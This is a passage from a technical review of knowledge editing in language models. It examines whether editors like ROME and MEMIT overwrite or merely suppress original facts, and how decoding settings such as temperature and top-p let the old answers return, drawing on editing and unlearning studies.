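*One Mask to Rule Them All* makes the stronger claim that ROME and MEMIT suppress the original fact without overwriting it. The researchers trained a single mask $K$ of zeros and ones and multiplied it, entry by entry, with the edited weight matrix $\hat{W}$, which deleted some weights and left the rest unchanged. The same mask had to work for every edit, so it could not be tailored to any one fact.

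The training loss has three parts. The first requires the log-probability of the original answer to be at least 3 higher than that of the new one. The second penalises the mask for deleting more than 10% of the weights. The third keeps the masked model's output distribution close to that of the unedited model. For ROME, the researchers trained on 3,000 separate CounterFact edits from ten relations and tested on 1,700 others from the same relations. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once, trained a mask on one of the edited layers, and tested it on a different batch of 1,000.

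| Editor and model | Weights deleted in masked layer | Original leads before mask | Original leads with mask, training edits | Original leads with mask, unseen edits | Same top prediction as unedited model, unseen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 0.2% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 | 10.0% | 0.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen-2.5 | 15.3% | 1.7% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
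| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 7.2% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 | 8.8% | 0.2% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen-2.5 | 7.9% | 0.0% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

The original answer was almost never the most probable answer before masking, but with the mask it was the most probable in 68% to 82% of unseen edits. Sampling uses the unmasked weights, so these figures don't measure how often an edited model reverts. An edit could leave the original answer with a probability of one in a thousand and still be easy to reverse by deleting weights.

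The paper's explanation is that edits work by "hijacking attention". In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited feed-forward block contribute about 35 times as much to the answer's logit as it normally would. Later attention layers then picked up and amplified this signal, while later feed-forward blocks behaved much as they had before the edit. Applying the mask removed most of the extra attention signal. The average probabilities are consistent with an unusually strong signal: the unedited GPT-2 XL gave the original answers only 0.045 on average, while the ROME-edited model gave the new ones 0.87. (The corresponding LLaMA-3.2 figures are about 0.00002 and 0.0002, so low that they probably don't refer to the token the model would actually output.)

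In another experiment, the researchers kept the mask in place while making new ROME edits, and editing success fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights. This result fits the attention account, but a mask trained to undo ROME's changes would probably interfere with new ones whatever the mechanism.

### Could the mask have supplied the answer?

Recovery by a trained mask doesn't prove that the model had kept the fact. The training loss uses the original answer, and for GPT-2 XL the mask has roughly ten million entries, enough to learn a good deal from training. The 3,000 training facts have only 236 distinct original answers, and the 1,700 test facts have 204. A mask that learned to favour common answers such as "French" would recover the original answer for many facts outside its training set.

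The mask can also succeed in the comparison between the two answers by weakening the new one enough, without restoring the original. A score of 100% isn't quite the right target either, since unedited GPT-2 XL already ranked the new answer above the original on about a fifth of CounterFact records. The last column of the table is more informative because it counts only cases where the masked model's top prediction matches the unedited model's. Those figures range from 60% to 78%.

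A shared mask can favour certain answers, but it cannot store which answer belongs to a subject absent from its training. That information must come from the remaining weights or from clues in the prompt, such as a French-sounding name. The mask also worked on ten relations absent from its training, where the original answer ranked first in 77% of edits for GPT-2 XL and 59% for LLaMA-3.2. The drop for LLaMA-3.2 suggests that some of the mask's success on that model depended on familiar relations.

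Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered original answers without changing the weights. They used 1,000 edited facts to train a prefix of 16 artificial input vectors, which they placed before every prompt. On 1,000 held-out facts, across three models and five editors, the edited model's top prediction then matched the unedited model's 80% of the time. With a prefix of ordinary text tokens, the match rate was 49%. The prefix is too small to store the held-out answers, but it was trained to reproduce original answers and match the unedited model's predictions.

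The same kind of prefix also improved factual recall in unedited models by a relative 54%. Baser and colleagues take this as evidence that the models contain facts that ordinary prompts don't bring out. The improvement may also show that a trained prefix does more than undo an edit, for example by teaching the model what form an answer should take. Meng and colleagues had already noted, citing earlier work, that prompts built from labelled facts risk teaching a model new knowledge instead of retrieving what it has.

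The best test is therefore a method that is not given the original answer. *One Mask to Rule Them All* includes a method that sets to zero the 30% of weights that the edit changed most, with no training. This put the original answer ahead in over 90% of cases. Choosing those weights requires comparing the edited matrix with the unedited one, but zeroing them does not restore their original values.

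In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reversed ROME edits without training or access to the unedited weights. They reasoned that ROME's rank-one change is large enough to dominate the edited matrix, so they split that matrix into singular components and deleted the largest few. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component was almost parallel to ROME's update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Deleting it alone restored the unedited model's next-token prediction in 87% of 310 edits. The best results, after deleting 10 to 15 components, were 94% for GPT-2 XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5.

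This procedure could not have supplied the original answers, so the remaining weights must have been enough to produce them. This is good evidence that the information survives ROME edits, though it does not establish that attention suppresses it. The procedure removed edits more reliably than it restored the original predictions. In Llama 3, with 15 components deleted, the new answer remained in only 6% of cases and the original prediction returned in 80%, while about one case in seven produced something else.

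The evidence is weaker for editors that spread their changes over several layers, particularly in newer models. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, made 100 CounterFact edits to each model and then tried to reverse 50 of them while keeping the rest. Their method trains gates on the largest singular components. The training target comes from the edited model with those components removed, so the method does not use the original answers either. On reworded prompts, where some predictions already matched the unedited model's before reversal, agreement with the unedited model rose from 21% to 96% for ROME on GPT-2 XL, but only from 26% to 50% for AlphaEdit on Llama 3. Either AlphaEdit destroys more of the original association, or its edits are harder to separate from the rest of the matrix.

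## How much probability remains, by editor and by prompt

The original answer keeps the least probability on the edit prompt. As the wording gets further from that prompt, editors differ more, and a larger share of the probability goes to answers that are neither the original nor the edited one.

### The edit prompt and its paraphrases

The margins Meng and colleagues published in 2022 are still a useful baseline. They made 7,500 separate CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL and 2,000 to GPT-J. The table gives the share of prompts on which the new answer beats the original, the average probability margin $m$, and the highest average probability the original answer can have, $(1-m)/2$. All figures are percentages.

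| Model and editor | New leads, edit prompt | Margin | Residual at most | New leads, paraphrases | Margin | Residual at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no edit | 22.2 | −4.8 | – | 24.7 | −5.0 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 98.8 | 0.6 | 87.9 | 46.6 | 26.7 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 91.5 | 4.3 | 48.7 | 28.9 | 35.6 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 84.3 | 33.9 | 33.1 | 75.4 | 14.6 | 42.7 |
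| MEND | 99.1 | 70.9 | 14.6 | 65.4 | 12.2 | 43.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 97.9 | 1.1 | 96.4 | 62.7 | 18.7 |
| GPT-J, no edit | 16.3 | −7.2 | – | 18.6 | −7.4 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.05 | 96.6 | 71.0 | 14.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 95.0 | 2.5 | 47.9 | 30.4 | 34.8 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 71.5 | 14.3 | 53.6 | 11.0 | 44.5 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.4 | 0.3 | 99.1 | 74.1 | 13.0 |

The bound is strict only for one-token answers, but this hardly matters on CounterFact, where 98% of the new answers are single tokens under Llama 3's tokenizer (Park and Jo, 2026, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*). GPT-2's tokenizer probably gives a similar share.

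ROME and MEND have almost the same success rate on the edit prompt in GPT-2 XL, but the original answer keeps an average probability of at most 1.1% after a ROME edit and at most 14.6% after a MEND edit. On paraphrases, these upper bounds rise to 18.7% and 43.9%. The actual averages are probably far lower, because the unedited models assigned little probability to the original answers.

Tests by Zhang and colleagues indicate how little probability the original answer may have before editing. Their EVOKE benchmark includes CounterFact prompts about other subjects for which the old object is correct. On these prompts, unedited GPT-2 XL gave that object an average probability of 6.4%, and GPT-J gave it 9.4%. If the original answers in Meng and colleagues' paraphrases also started at about 6.4% in GPT-2 XL, and editing did not raise them, then ROME's margin of 62.7 points leaves about a quarter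 of the probability, or more, for third answers. MEND's margin of 12.2 points leaves at least three quarters. MEND's margin on paraphrases would then be small mostly because the new answer gained little probability, while the original answer stayed roughly where it had been.

If the edit raises only the new answer's logit, the original answer's probability would fall, by a rough estimate, from 6.4% to about 0.1% on the edit prompt and 2% on paraphrases after ROME. After MEND, it would fall to about 2% on the edit prompt and 5% on paraphrases.

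These low figures depend on the low starting probability. If the model gave the original answer 64% before the edit, that answer would keep a probability of about 15% at ROME's paraphrase margin, close to the ceiling of 18.7%. People often want to update facts the model knows well, so CounterFact averages from these two models are likely to understate the residual in practice.

Averages can also combine prompts where the edit carried over strongly with prompts where it failed. After constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far each weight can move, the new answer led on only 48.7% of paraphrases for GPT-2 XL, but the average margin was still 28.9 points. The margin is zero or negative wherever the new answer doesn't lead, so it must have averaged at least 59 points where it did.

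A large margin may also come with damage to other facts, because some editors suppress the original answer partly by giving the new one almost everywhere. Ordinary fine-tuning gave GPT-J a margin of 71 points on paraphrases, nearly as high as ROME's, but the fine-tuned model gave the correct object the higher probability on only 10% of prompts about neighbouring subjects, compared with 79% after ROME. A version of MEND trained on CounterFact had the best paraphrase margin of any editor on GPT-2 XL, 65.6 points, but got only 5.5% of the neighbouring prompts right.

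How often the new answer leads also depends on which layer ROME edits. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 100 CounterFact edits to GPT-J at each of several depths. On the edit prompt, the new answer led in 100% of cases after edits to layer 5 and 94% after edits to layer 20. On paraphrases, the figures were 99.5% and 73%. He, Chen and colleagues suggest that rewording a prompt changes the subject's internal representation more in later layers, so it no longer triggers the edit. The decline was larger under greedy decoding. On reworded questions from MQuAKE, the edited model gave the new answer 80% to 93% of the time after edits to layer 5, but only 28% to 32% after edits to layer 20.

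Success rates on paraphrases are often higher in newer open models, at least for ROME and MEMIT. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* applied EVOKE to several of these models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the new answer beat the original on 99.2% of paraphrases after ROME and 99.4% after MEMIT, compared with 95.1% and 95.8% in Mistral-7B. MEND again did worse, at 77.6% and 67.5%. In the older Llama-2-7B, Zhang and colleagues found 93.6% for ROME and 96.8% for MEMIT. These rates count how often the new answer beat the original, so they don't show how much probability the original kept.

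### Two-step questions

On EVOKE's two-step questions, such as which college Microsoft's founder attended, the original answer is the one that followed from the old fact. Zhang and colleagues tested 822 of these questions and reported its average probability, in percent:

| Editor | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.87 | 12.61 | 21.79 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 7.13 | 10.77 | 19.47 |
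| MEND | 4.75 | 12.21 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 4.10 | 8.35 | 9.26 |
| MEMIT | 4.28 | 5.82 | 6.05 |
| ROME | 3.43 | 3.65 | 9.06 |

In GPT-J, the original answer kept 29% of its earlier probability after ROME, 46% after MEMIT and 97% after MEND. MEND also put the new answer ahead on 97% of edit prompts there, so an edit can succeed on its own prompt while barely affecting the answers that depend on it. The order of ROME and MEMIT is reversed in Llama-2-7B, where the original answer kept 42% after ROME and 28% after MEMIT.

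Not all of this decline means that the models worked out the new consequence. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the edit target, a wrong answer here, had 41% of the probability, which left less for every other answer. If the edit had only raised the target's logit, the original answer would have fallen from 12.6% to about 7.5%. It actually fell to 3.7%, so crowding out would account for somewhat more than half of the drop. For fine-tuning, the same calculation gives 7.3%, slightly below the observed 8.35%. Crowding out could therefore explain fine-tuning's whole effect on the original answer. (Applying the formula to averages is crude, because questions differ in how much probability each answer starts with.)

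Zhang and colleagues call this spread of the new answer "Editing Overfit", and it extends to questions unrelated to the edited relation. One of their edits changes the birthplace of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. The benchmark then asks about his profession, a question to which Philadelphia is not a sensible answer. On such questions, ROME raised the new answer's average probability in GPT-J from 0.6% to 54% and lowered the correct answer's from 7% to 1.8%. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* reports that current models still have this problem. After MEMIT edits to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, the new answer beat the correct one on 70% to 75% of questions about the same subject.

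An editor can keep the original answer's probability low by forcing the new answer everywhere, and reducing this overfit raises that probability again. Zhang and colleagues developed an addition to ROME and MEMIT that trains the edited model to process a prompt much as the unedited model would with the new fact in its context. For GPT-J on two-step questions, adding it to ROME lowered the edit target's probability from 41% to 11% and raised the original answer's from 3.7% to 6.4%, while the correct answer's stayed at about 17% or 18%. The original answer's probability also rose in the other two models, with both editors.

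All these figures are for completing a sentence directly, but chat models usually reason before answering. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* put the two-step questions to edited chat models as ordinary user messages, and a language model graded the replies from 0 to 5 for agreement with the new fact. Rescaled to 100 points, Qwen3.5-9B's average score was 6 before editing and 66 after ROME edits. After the edits, about 57% of replies received the top score and 24% received zero.

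In 81% of the correct replies, the edited model stated the intermediate fact before drawing the conclusion. The most important probability in such a reply is at the intermediate step, where the model must name Microsoft's founder itself. If it writes Bill Gates, the rest of the reasoning will probably follow from the old fact. The grades don't show how many of the zero grades came about this way.

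### Text about the old answer before the question

The highest residuals come from prompts that mention the old answer. Xie and colleagues added three kinds of text to the prompts. For each kind, the table gives the percentage of prompts on which the edited LLaMA3-8B-Instruct output the original answer. PMET is a variant of MEMIT that optimises attention and feed-forward outputs together but changes only feed-forward weights.

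| Editor | CounterFact: Wikipedia | Repeated name | Question | zsRE: Wikipedia | Repeated name | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 | 67.6 | 89.2 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 | 47.9 | 59.6 | 33.8 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 | 33.8 | 33.1 | 52.7 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 46.4 | 28.4 |
| PMET | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 | 38.0 | 47.6 | 41.9 |
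| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 | 43.7 | 61.5 | 46.0 |

These rates come from a test set in which every prompt had already caused a reversion with ROME, MEMIT or MEND. Xie and colleagues also left out facts that the unedited model got wrong under greedy decoding. The rate among all prompts that mention an old answer must be lower, but they published counts only for the prompts they kept, not for all the prompts they tried.

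Comparisons between editors are a little more reliable, though the selection affects them too. The selection should inflate the rates for ROME, MEMIT and MEND, because the test set was built from their failures. AlphaEdit and PMET were not used to build it, yet they reverted more often than any of those three on CounterFact with Wikipedia text or repeated names, so they seem to be more vulnerable, at least on those prompts. Small differences mean little, since the CounterFact test with Wikipedia text had 91 prompts, judging by the percentages, and ROME and MEMIT differ by only two prompts.

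The ranking doesn't hold for other data or models. Fine-tuning had the lowest reversion rates on CounterFact for two of the three kinds of text and the highest for all three on zsRE. It scored only 74% to 76% on zsRE's plain edit prompts, so some of its reversions there may be edits that failed in the first place. With Wikipedia text on CounterFact, MEMIT reverted on 35% of prompts in Qwen2.5-7B and 74% in Qwen2.5-14B, although each model had its own set of prompts.

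Xie and colleagues also reported average probabilities on prompts with added text, across three models edited with ROME or MEMIT. The original answer averaged 55% to 58% and the new one 12% to 16%. Other answers made up the remaining 26% to 31%, again a substantial share.

EVOKE gives some idea of how much a model may be copying a name from the prompt, though it uses the name of the new answer. Zhang and colleagues put the edited statement linking Spike Hughes to Philadelphia before questions about other subjects, such as where the motorsport official Max Mosley came from. In unedited Llama-2-7B, adding the statement raised the average probability of the new answer, which is wrong for these questions, from 1.2% to 16.4%. In GPT-J it rose from 0.3% to 4.6%.

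Just mentioning a name can therefore make it a much more likely answer, even to a question about someone else. Naming an unrelated person of the same type before the edit prompt would help separate copying from recall. The distinction may not matter for a deployed system, because a user who mentions Theresa May and then asks about the prime minister gets the wrong answer either way.

### Diffusion models and longer answers

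Park and Jo tested editing in masked diffusion models. These models start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over several steps, usually beginning with the token predicted with the most confidence rather than going from left to right. Park and Jo adapted MEMIT to two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, and compared them with the conventional models Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Their scoring method is well suited to finding reversions. They generate one output per prompt, long enough to fit the longer of the old and new answers, and search it for both. For edited prompts, however, they report only the new answer's rate. They report the old answer's rate for neighbouring subjects, where it is correct.

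On 500 CounterFact edits, LLaDA produced the new answer on 91% of edit prompts and 56% of paraphrases, and Dream did so on 97% and 51%. Constrained fine-tuning of LLaDA reached 99% and 28%, the same pattern Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL four years earlier. The paraphrase rates are lower than the 95% or more that MEMIT often achieves in conventional models, but those higher figures require only that the new answer be more probable than the original, whereas here the model has to generate it.

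Longer answers reduced edit success much more in diffusion models than in autoregressive ones. Park and Jo used facts from KAMEL, a dataset with many multi-token answers, and tested 200 edits at each answer length. When answers went from one token to four, success fell from 98% to 89% in Llama 3 and from 100% to 95% in Qwen2.5, both autoregressive. In the diffusion models, it fell from 92% to 27% in LLaDA and from 97% to 34% in Dream.

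In 60% to 74% of LLaDA's failures, depending on the answer's length, the output had at least one token of the new answer in the right place, so most failures were not reversions. For the target "trance", which the tokenizer splits into "tr" and "ance", LLaDA wrote "dance" in one case and "trit" in another. Outputs with no token of the new answer in place made up about 11% of all edits for two-token answers, 25% for three and 30% for four. The rate of complete reversion can't be higher than these figures, unless the old and new answers share a token in the same position, as "New York" and "New Orleans" do. It could be much lower, since some of these outputs may not match the old answer either.

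Park and Jo traced the partial failures to a mismatch between editing and generation. Their first version of MEMIT optimised the new answer with all its positions blank, but during generation some of those positions are already filled. When Park and Jo supplied one correct token, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong in 33% to 53% of cases that had been fully correct. Conventional models avoid this mismatch because editing and generation both condition each token on the ones before it. Including partly filled answers in the optimisation raised success on four-token answers from 27% to 73% in LLaDA and from 34% to 80% in Dream.

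Conventional models can also fail on facts about well-known entities. Park and Jo made 100 single edits from the part of RippleEdits that covers popular entities, most of whose names have several tokens. MEMIT's edits passed the benchmark's check on the edited fact 99% of the time on Qwen2.5 but only 44% on Llama 3, where MEMIT's success rate on CounterFact was 99%. The pass rate doesn't separate reversions from other wrong answers, but the gap between the two benchmarks on Llama 3 suggests that CounterFact's one-token answers make some editors look more reliable than they are on facts people are likely to ask about.

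Studies of large numbers of edits mostly measure success and side effects. Zhang and colleagues found that MEMIT's paraphrase success in EVOKE declined slightly as they edited more facts at once. Park and Jo made up to 2,000 edits at once, and LLaDA still gave the old object for neighbouring subjects 17% to 18% of the time, about as often as before editing. The edits therefore did not spread to other subjects, but this result does not measure how much probability the old answer kept on the 2,000 edited facts.

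## How temperature and nucleus sampling bring the original answer back

With the same residual probability, a system can return the old answer in one draw out of five or never, depending on how it decodes. Temperature changes the odds between the two answers gradually. Nucleus sampling either keeps the old answer as a candidate or excludes it entirely, usually depending on the new answer's probability.

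### Temperature and the odds between two answers

Take two answers of one token each. Dividing both logits by $T$ also divides the difference between them by $T$, so

$$\frac{P_T(\text{new})}{P_T(\text{old})} = e^{(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})/T} = \left(\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}\right)^{1/T}$$

Temperature raises the new-to-old odds to the power $1/T$. Among draws that give one of the two answers, the old answer's share is therefore

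$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\ell/T}}$$

where $\ell$ is the log-odds margin at temperature 1.

Suppose an edit leaves the new answer with probability 0.80, the old one with 0.15, and five other tokens with 0.01 each. The log-odds margin between the new and old answers is 1.67. The old answer's share of their combined probability is 15.8% at $T = 1$, 8.4% at 0.7, 3.4% at 0.5 and 24.7% at 1.5. Temperature makes a bigger relative difference when the margin is wide. At odds of 100 to 1, the old answer's share is 0.01% at $T = 0.5$ and 4.4% at $T = 1.5$. That is a more than 400-fold increase, compared with about sevenfold in the first example.

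Lowering the temperature helps only on prompts where the edit has already put the new answer ahead. If the old answer leads, $\ell$ is negative, and a lower temperature makes the old answer more likely relative to the new one. Greedy decoding then returns the old answer every time, while sampling can still return the new one.

Even there, the old answer's share of the pair can fall while its actual probability rises, because other answers compete too. Differentiating the log-probability of a token $v$ gives

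$$\frac{d \ln P_T(v)}{dT} = \frac{\bar{z}_T - z_v}{T^2}$$

where $\bar{z}_T$ is the average logit, weighted by the sampling probabilities. Raising the temperature makes the old answer more probable only while its logit is below this average. In the example, its probability goes from 15% at $T = 1$ to 20.5% at 1.5, peaks just under 22% at about 2.1, and then declines as the five minor tokens catch up. With a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, a very high temperature produces mostly nonsense.

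Lowering the temperature can therefore also make the old answer more common. Suppose the new answer has probability 0.30, the old one has 0.25, and 450 other tokens share the rest equally. Going from $T = 1$ to $T = 0.5$ nearly eliminates the other tokens, so the old answer's probability rises from 25% to 41%, even though its share of the two answers' combined probability falls from 45% to 41%. Reworded prompts can resemble this case, since answers other than the old and new ones often hold much of the probability.

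### The nucleus threshold

A token stays in the nucleus only if the probabilities of the tokens ranked above it add up to less than $p$. When the old answer ranks second, behind the new one, it stays in the nucleus exactly when the new answer's probability $p_{\text{new}}$ is less than $p$.

In the first example, at $T = 1$, a top-p of 0.8 removes the old answer because the new answer reaches the threshold alone. A top-p of 0.9 keeps the old answer and raises its chance from 15% to 15.8%, because the five minor tokens drop out and the two remaining answers share the probability those tokens had. If the new answer's probability were even slightly lower, at 0.799 instead of 0.80, a top-p of 0.8 would keep the old answer, and its chance would rise from zero to about 16%.

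Nucleus sampling keeps the old answer if the tokens ranked above it have a total probability below top-p. The old answer's residual probability doesn't directly matter. With a top-p of 0.5, sampling excludes an old answer at 0.49 if the new one has 0.51. With a top-p of 0.9, it keeps an old answer at 0.02 that ranks second to a new answer at 0.89.

ROME's search stops early only when the new answer's average probability is at least 0.951. If an edit keeps that probability on its own prompt after the weight change, a top-p of 0.95 would exclude the old answer. This exclusion is less reliable on paraphrases. For GPT-2 XL, ROME's average paraphrase margin of 62.7 points and estimated residual of about 2% put the new answer's probability at about 65% on average. It must therefore have been below 90% on at least 28% of the paraphrases, where a top-p of 0.9 lets in at least one other token, though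 not necessarily the old answer.

The order of temperature and nucleus selection also matters. Many systems apply temperature first and then choose the nucleus from the adjusted probabilities. Ji and colleagues define top-p sampling in the opposite order, choosing the nucleus from the model's unadjusted probabilities and then applying temperature inside it. The table gives the old answer's chance, in percent, for the example under both orders.

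| Temperature | No top-p | Top-p 0.9, temperature first | Top-p 0.9, nucleus first | Top-p 0.8, temperature first | Top-p 0.8, nucleus first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 8.3 | 0 | 8.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 15.0 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 20.5 | 22.0 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 0 |

At $T = 0.7$ with a top-p of 0.9, applying temperature first raises the new answer's probability to 0.908, which exceeds the top-p threshold and so excludes the old answer. Choosing the nucleus first leaves the old answer at 8.4%. At $T = 1.5$ with a top-p of 0.8, the effect is reversed. Applying temperature first lowers the new answer's probability to 0.63, so the nucleus includes the old answer, which then has a higher probability than it would without a cut-off. A study that reports its temperature and top-p but not the order in which it applied them hasn't fully specified how it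 sampled.

### From one token to a whole answer

When an answer has several tokens, the sampler applies temperature and the cut-off at each one. The token where the old and new answers diverge usually matters most. In the toy example, a low temperature or a strict top-p makes the sampler less likely to pick "Theresa", the first token of the old answer. But if it does pick "Theresa", the model gives "May" a probability of 0.95, and the same settings raise that probability further.

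Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, observed this in a model after unlearning. They drew 500 responses per question at temperature 1 with no cut-off. One question was about the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland (£45.50), which unlearning was meant to remove. After "£", the average probability was 0.18 for "4", 0.64 for the next digit and 0.86 for the last. These averages seem to come from just two responses that gave the price, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

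Temperature acts on tokens rather than whole answers, so its effect also depends on how many tokens can begin each answer. Suppose the new answer's 0.80 is split equally between "Boris" and "Johnson" as opening tokens, while the old answer still has its 0.15 on one token. At $T = 0.5$, the old answer's probability is then 6.6%, compared with 3.4% without the split. If the old answer's probability is split instead, lowering the temperature reduces it more.

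A chat reply rarely begins with the answer. The model also samples the words before it, and those words become part of the context. A reply that begins "The Conservative leader who took office in 2016 is" will probably continue with Theresa May, however well the edit works on its own prompt. Higher temperatures make such unusual openings more likely. The probability of the old answer on the edit prompt doesn't account for these replies, because it measures only replies that start with the answer.

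### Long text that returns to the old fact

In an early study of longer outputs, *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) found that edited models contradicted themselves. They had the models write one passage about the subject of the edit and another about a closely related subject. They sampled from at most the 50 most probable tokens, at temperature 0.9 with a top-p of 0.95, after greedy decoding gave much worse scores.

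In one passage, the model wrote that Nintendo created the iPod, as the edit required, and in the next sentence that Apple did. In another case, the model described a man as a woman's cousin in one passage and as her husband in the other. These examples came from 200 pairs of passages that Rosati and colleagues chose because the pairs had low automatic ratings, so they don't show how often such contradictions occur.

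In passages about the edited subject, Llama-2-7B-chat's average agreement with the edit rose from 2.2 before editing to 5.4 after ROME edits, on a seven-point scale. In passages about the related subject, it rose only from 2.0 to 3.5. Average consistency between the two passages fell from 6.6 to 5.8. These scores don't distinguish a return to the old fact from other errors, and they come from only one decoding setting, so they can't show the effect of temperature.

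*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test that gives a rough idea of how often the old answer comes back later in a text. The test counts an edit as successful only if the output contains the new answer and never mentions the old one. Each edit prompt comes after a sentence built around a word associated with the old answer. For example, if the edit changed Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon, the sentence might mention the iPhone.

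With MEMIT on Llama 3, success after such sentences was 86.5% when Park and colleagues checked 10 tokens and 72.7% when they checked 50. All five editors tested at both lengths did worse at the longer one, by 3 to 14 percentage points. After sentences related to the new answer, MEMIT scored almost the same at both lengths, 88.7% and 88.0%. If the two tests used the same edits, much of the gap must come from old answers that appeared after the first 10 tokens. Some of those mentions may be harmless, such as a remark that Cook used to work for Apple.

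The longer the text, the more chances the model has to state the fact and sample the old answer. Once the model has written the new answer, having it in the context should make the model more likely to repeat it, but the iPod passage shows that this doesn't always happen.

### A grid of settings from unlearning

The most systematic comparison of temperature and top-p comes from research on unlearning. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on facts about invented authors (the TOFU benchmark), LLaMA2-7B on BBC news stories (MUSE-News) and Zephyr-7B on hazardous biology (WMDP), all material the models should have forgotten. They drew 200 responses per question, with temperature and top-p values of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0. For one method on MUSE-News, they also tried all 25 combinations of five temperatures and five top-p values from 0.2 to 1.0.

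Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ responses. On TOFU it stayed nearly flat at a top-p of 0.2, even at temperature 1 and with many responses. With a top-p of 1.0, forgotten facts came back clearly even at temperature 0.2. In one example, a model unlearned with a method called NPO was asked for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv. Even the most revealing of 128 responses gave a wrong name with a top-p of 0.2, but at least one gave the right name, Moshe Ben-David, with a top-p of 1.0.

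On MUSE-News, raising either temperature or top-p increased leakage, and top-p again had more effect. The same was true on WMDP for one of the two unlearning methods tested. With the other, NPO, the multiple-choice score on WMDP stayed at 26% at all settings, which is about chance for four options. That model often wrote gibberish in free responses, so its low leakage came with general damage to the model. On TOFU and MUSE-News, the settings hardly changed performance on facts the models were supposed to keep.

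Top-p mattered more than temperature because the nucleus threshold can remove every token except the most likely one. With a top-p of 0.2, this happens whenever that token has at least 20% of the probability. A short factual answer has few positions where the most likely token falls below 20%, so sampling is almost the same as greedy decoding and temperature has little effect. Temperature may have had more effect on MUSE-News because replies to its questions can begin in many different ways.

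A top-p of 1.0 removes no tokens. A temperature of 0.2 raises the odds between two tokens to the fifth power, so if the original answer's token has odds of 1 to 5 against the most likely token, its chance of being sampled drops to about 1 in 3,000. At odds of 1 to 1.2, it is still sampled more than a quarter of the time. At such a low temperature, the original answer should therefore return mainly when the two tokens are almost equally likely, unless someone draws a very large number of responses.

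The finding also depends on which values the grid compares. A top-p of 0.2 is far stricter than the 0.95 that Rosati and colleagues used, and temperature can matter a great deal at 0.95. In the worked example, with temperature applied first, the old answer's chance at that top-p rises from zero at $T = 0.5$ to about 21% at $T = 1.5$. The grid results therefore don't show that operators can ignore temperature when they use a mild cut-off.

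Averages can also hide how sampling changes the results on individual questions. For the NPO model on TOFU, 19.0% of greedy responses leaked the forgotten answer, compared with 20.5% of responses sampled at temperature 1 with no cut-off. These rates are close because two large shifts nearly cancel out. On questions where greedy decoding leaked the answer, only 62.4% of the samples did, while on the remaining questions 10.7% of the samples leaked it. About two fifths of all leaking samples therefore came from questions where greedy decoding had not leaked. The odds rule predicts this pattern when the forgotten answer leads on some questions and trails on others.

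A model can appear to leak answers it never learned. Reisizadeh and colleagues scored a model retrained from scratch without the facts about the authors to be forgotten. Its measured leakage rate was 8.3% under greedy decoding and 16.8% under sampling. These apparent leaks must be lucky guesses or the result of overly generous scoring. The NPO model's rate under sampling was only 3.7 percentage points higher, so much of its measured leakage may have the same explanation.

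### Sampling models after an edit

In *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote six paraphrases of each question and used nucleus sampling to draw five responses to each, both before and after the edit. They kept the decoding settings fixed but did not report their values.

They converted each response to a vector that represents its meaning, then measured two distances: how far responses to the same paraphrase were from their average, and how far apart the averages for different paraphrases were. The mean of the two is the total uncertainty $U$, and the reported result is its relative growth after the edit:

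$$\Delta U = \frac{U_{\text{post}} - U_{\text{pre}}}{U_{\text{pre}}}$$

The growth was positive for every editor, model and dataset they tested. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Test set | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | Fine-tuning | MEND | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Recent Wikidata facts | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
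| Counterfactual Wikidata edits | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

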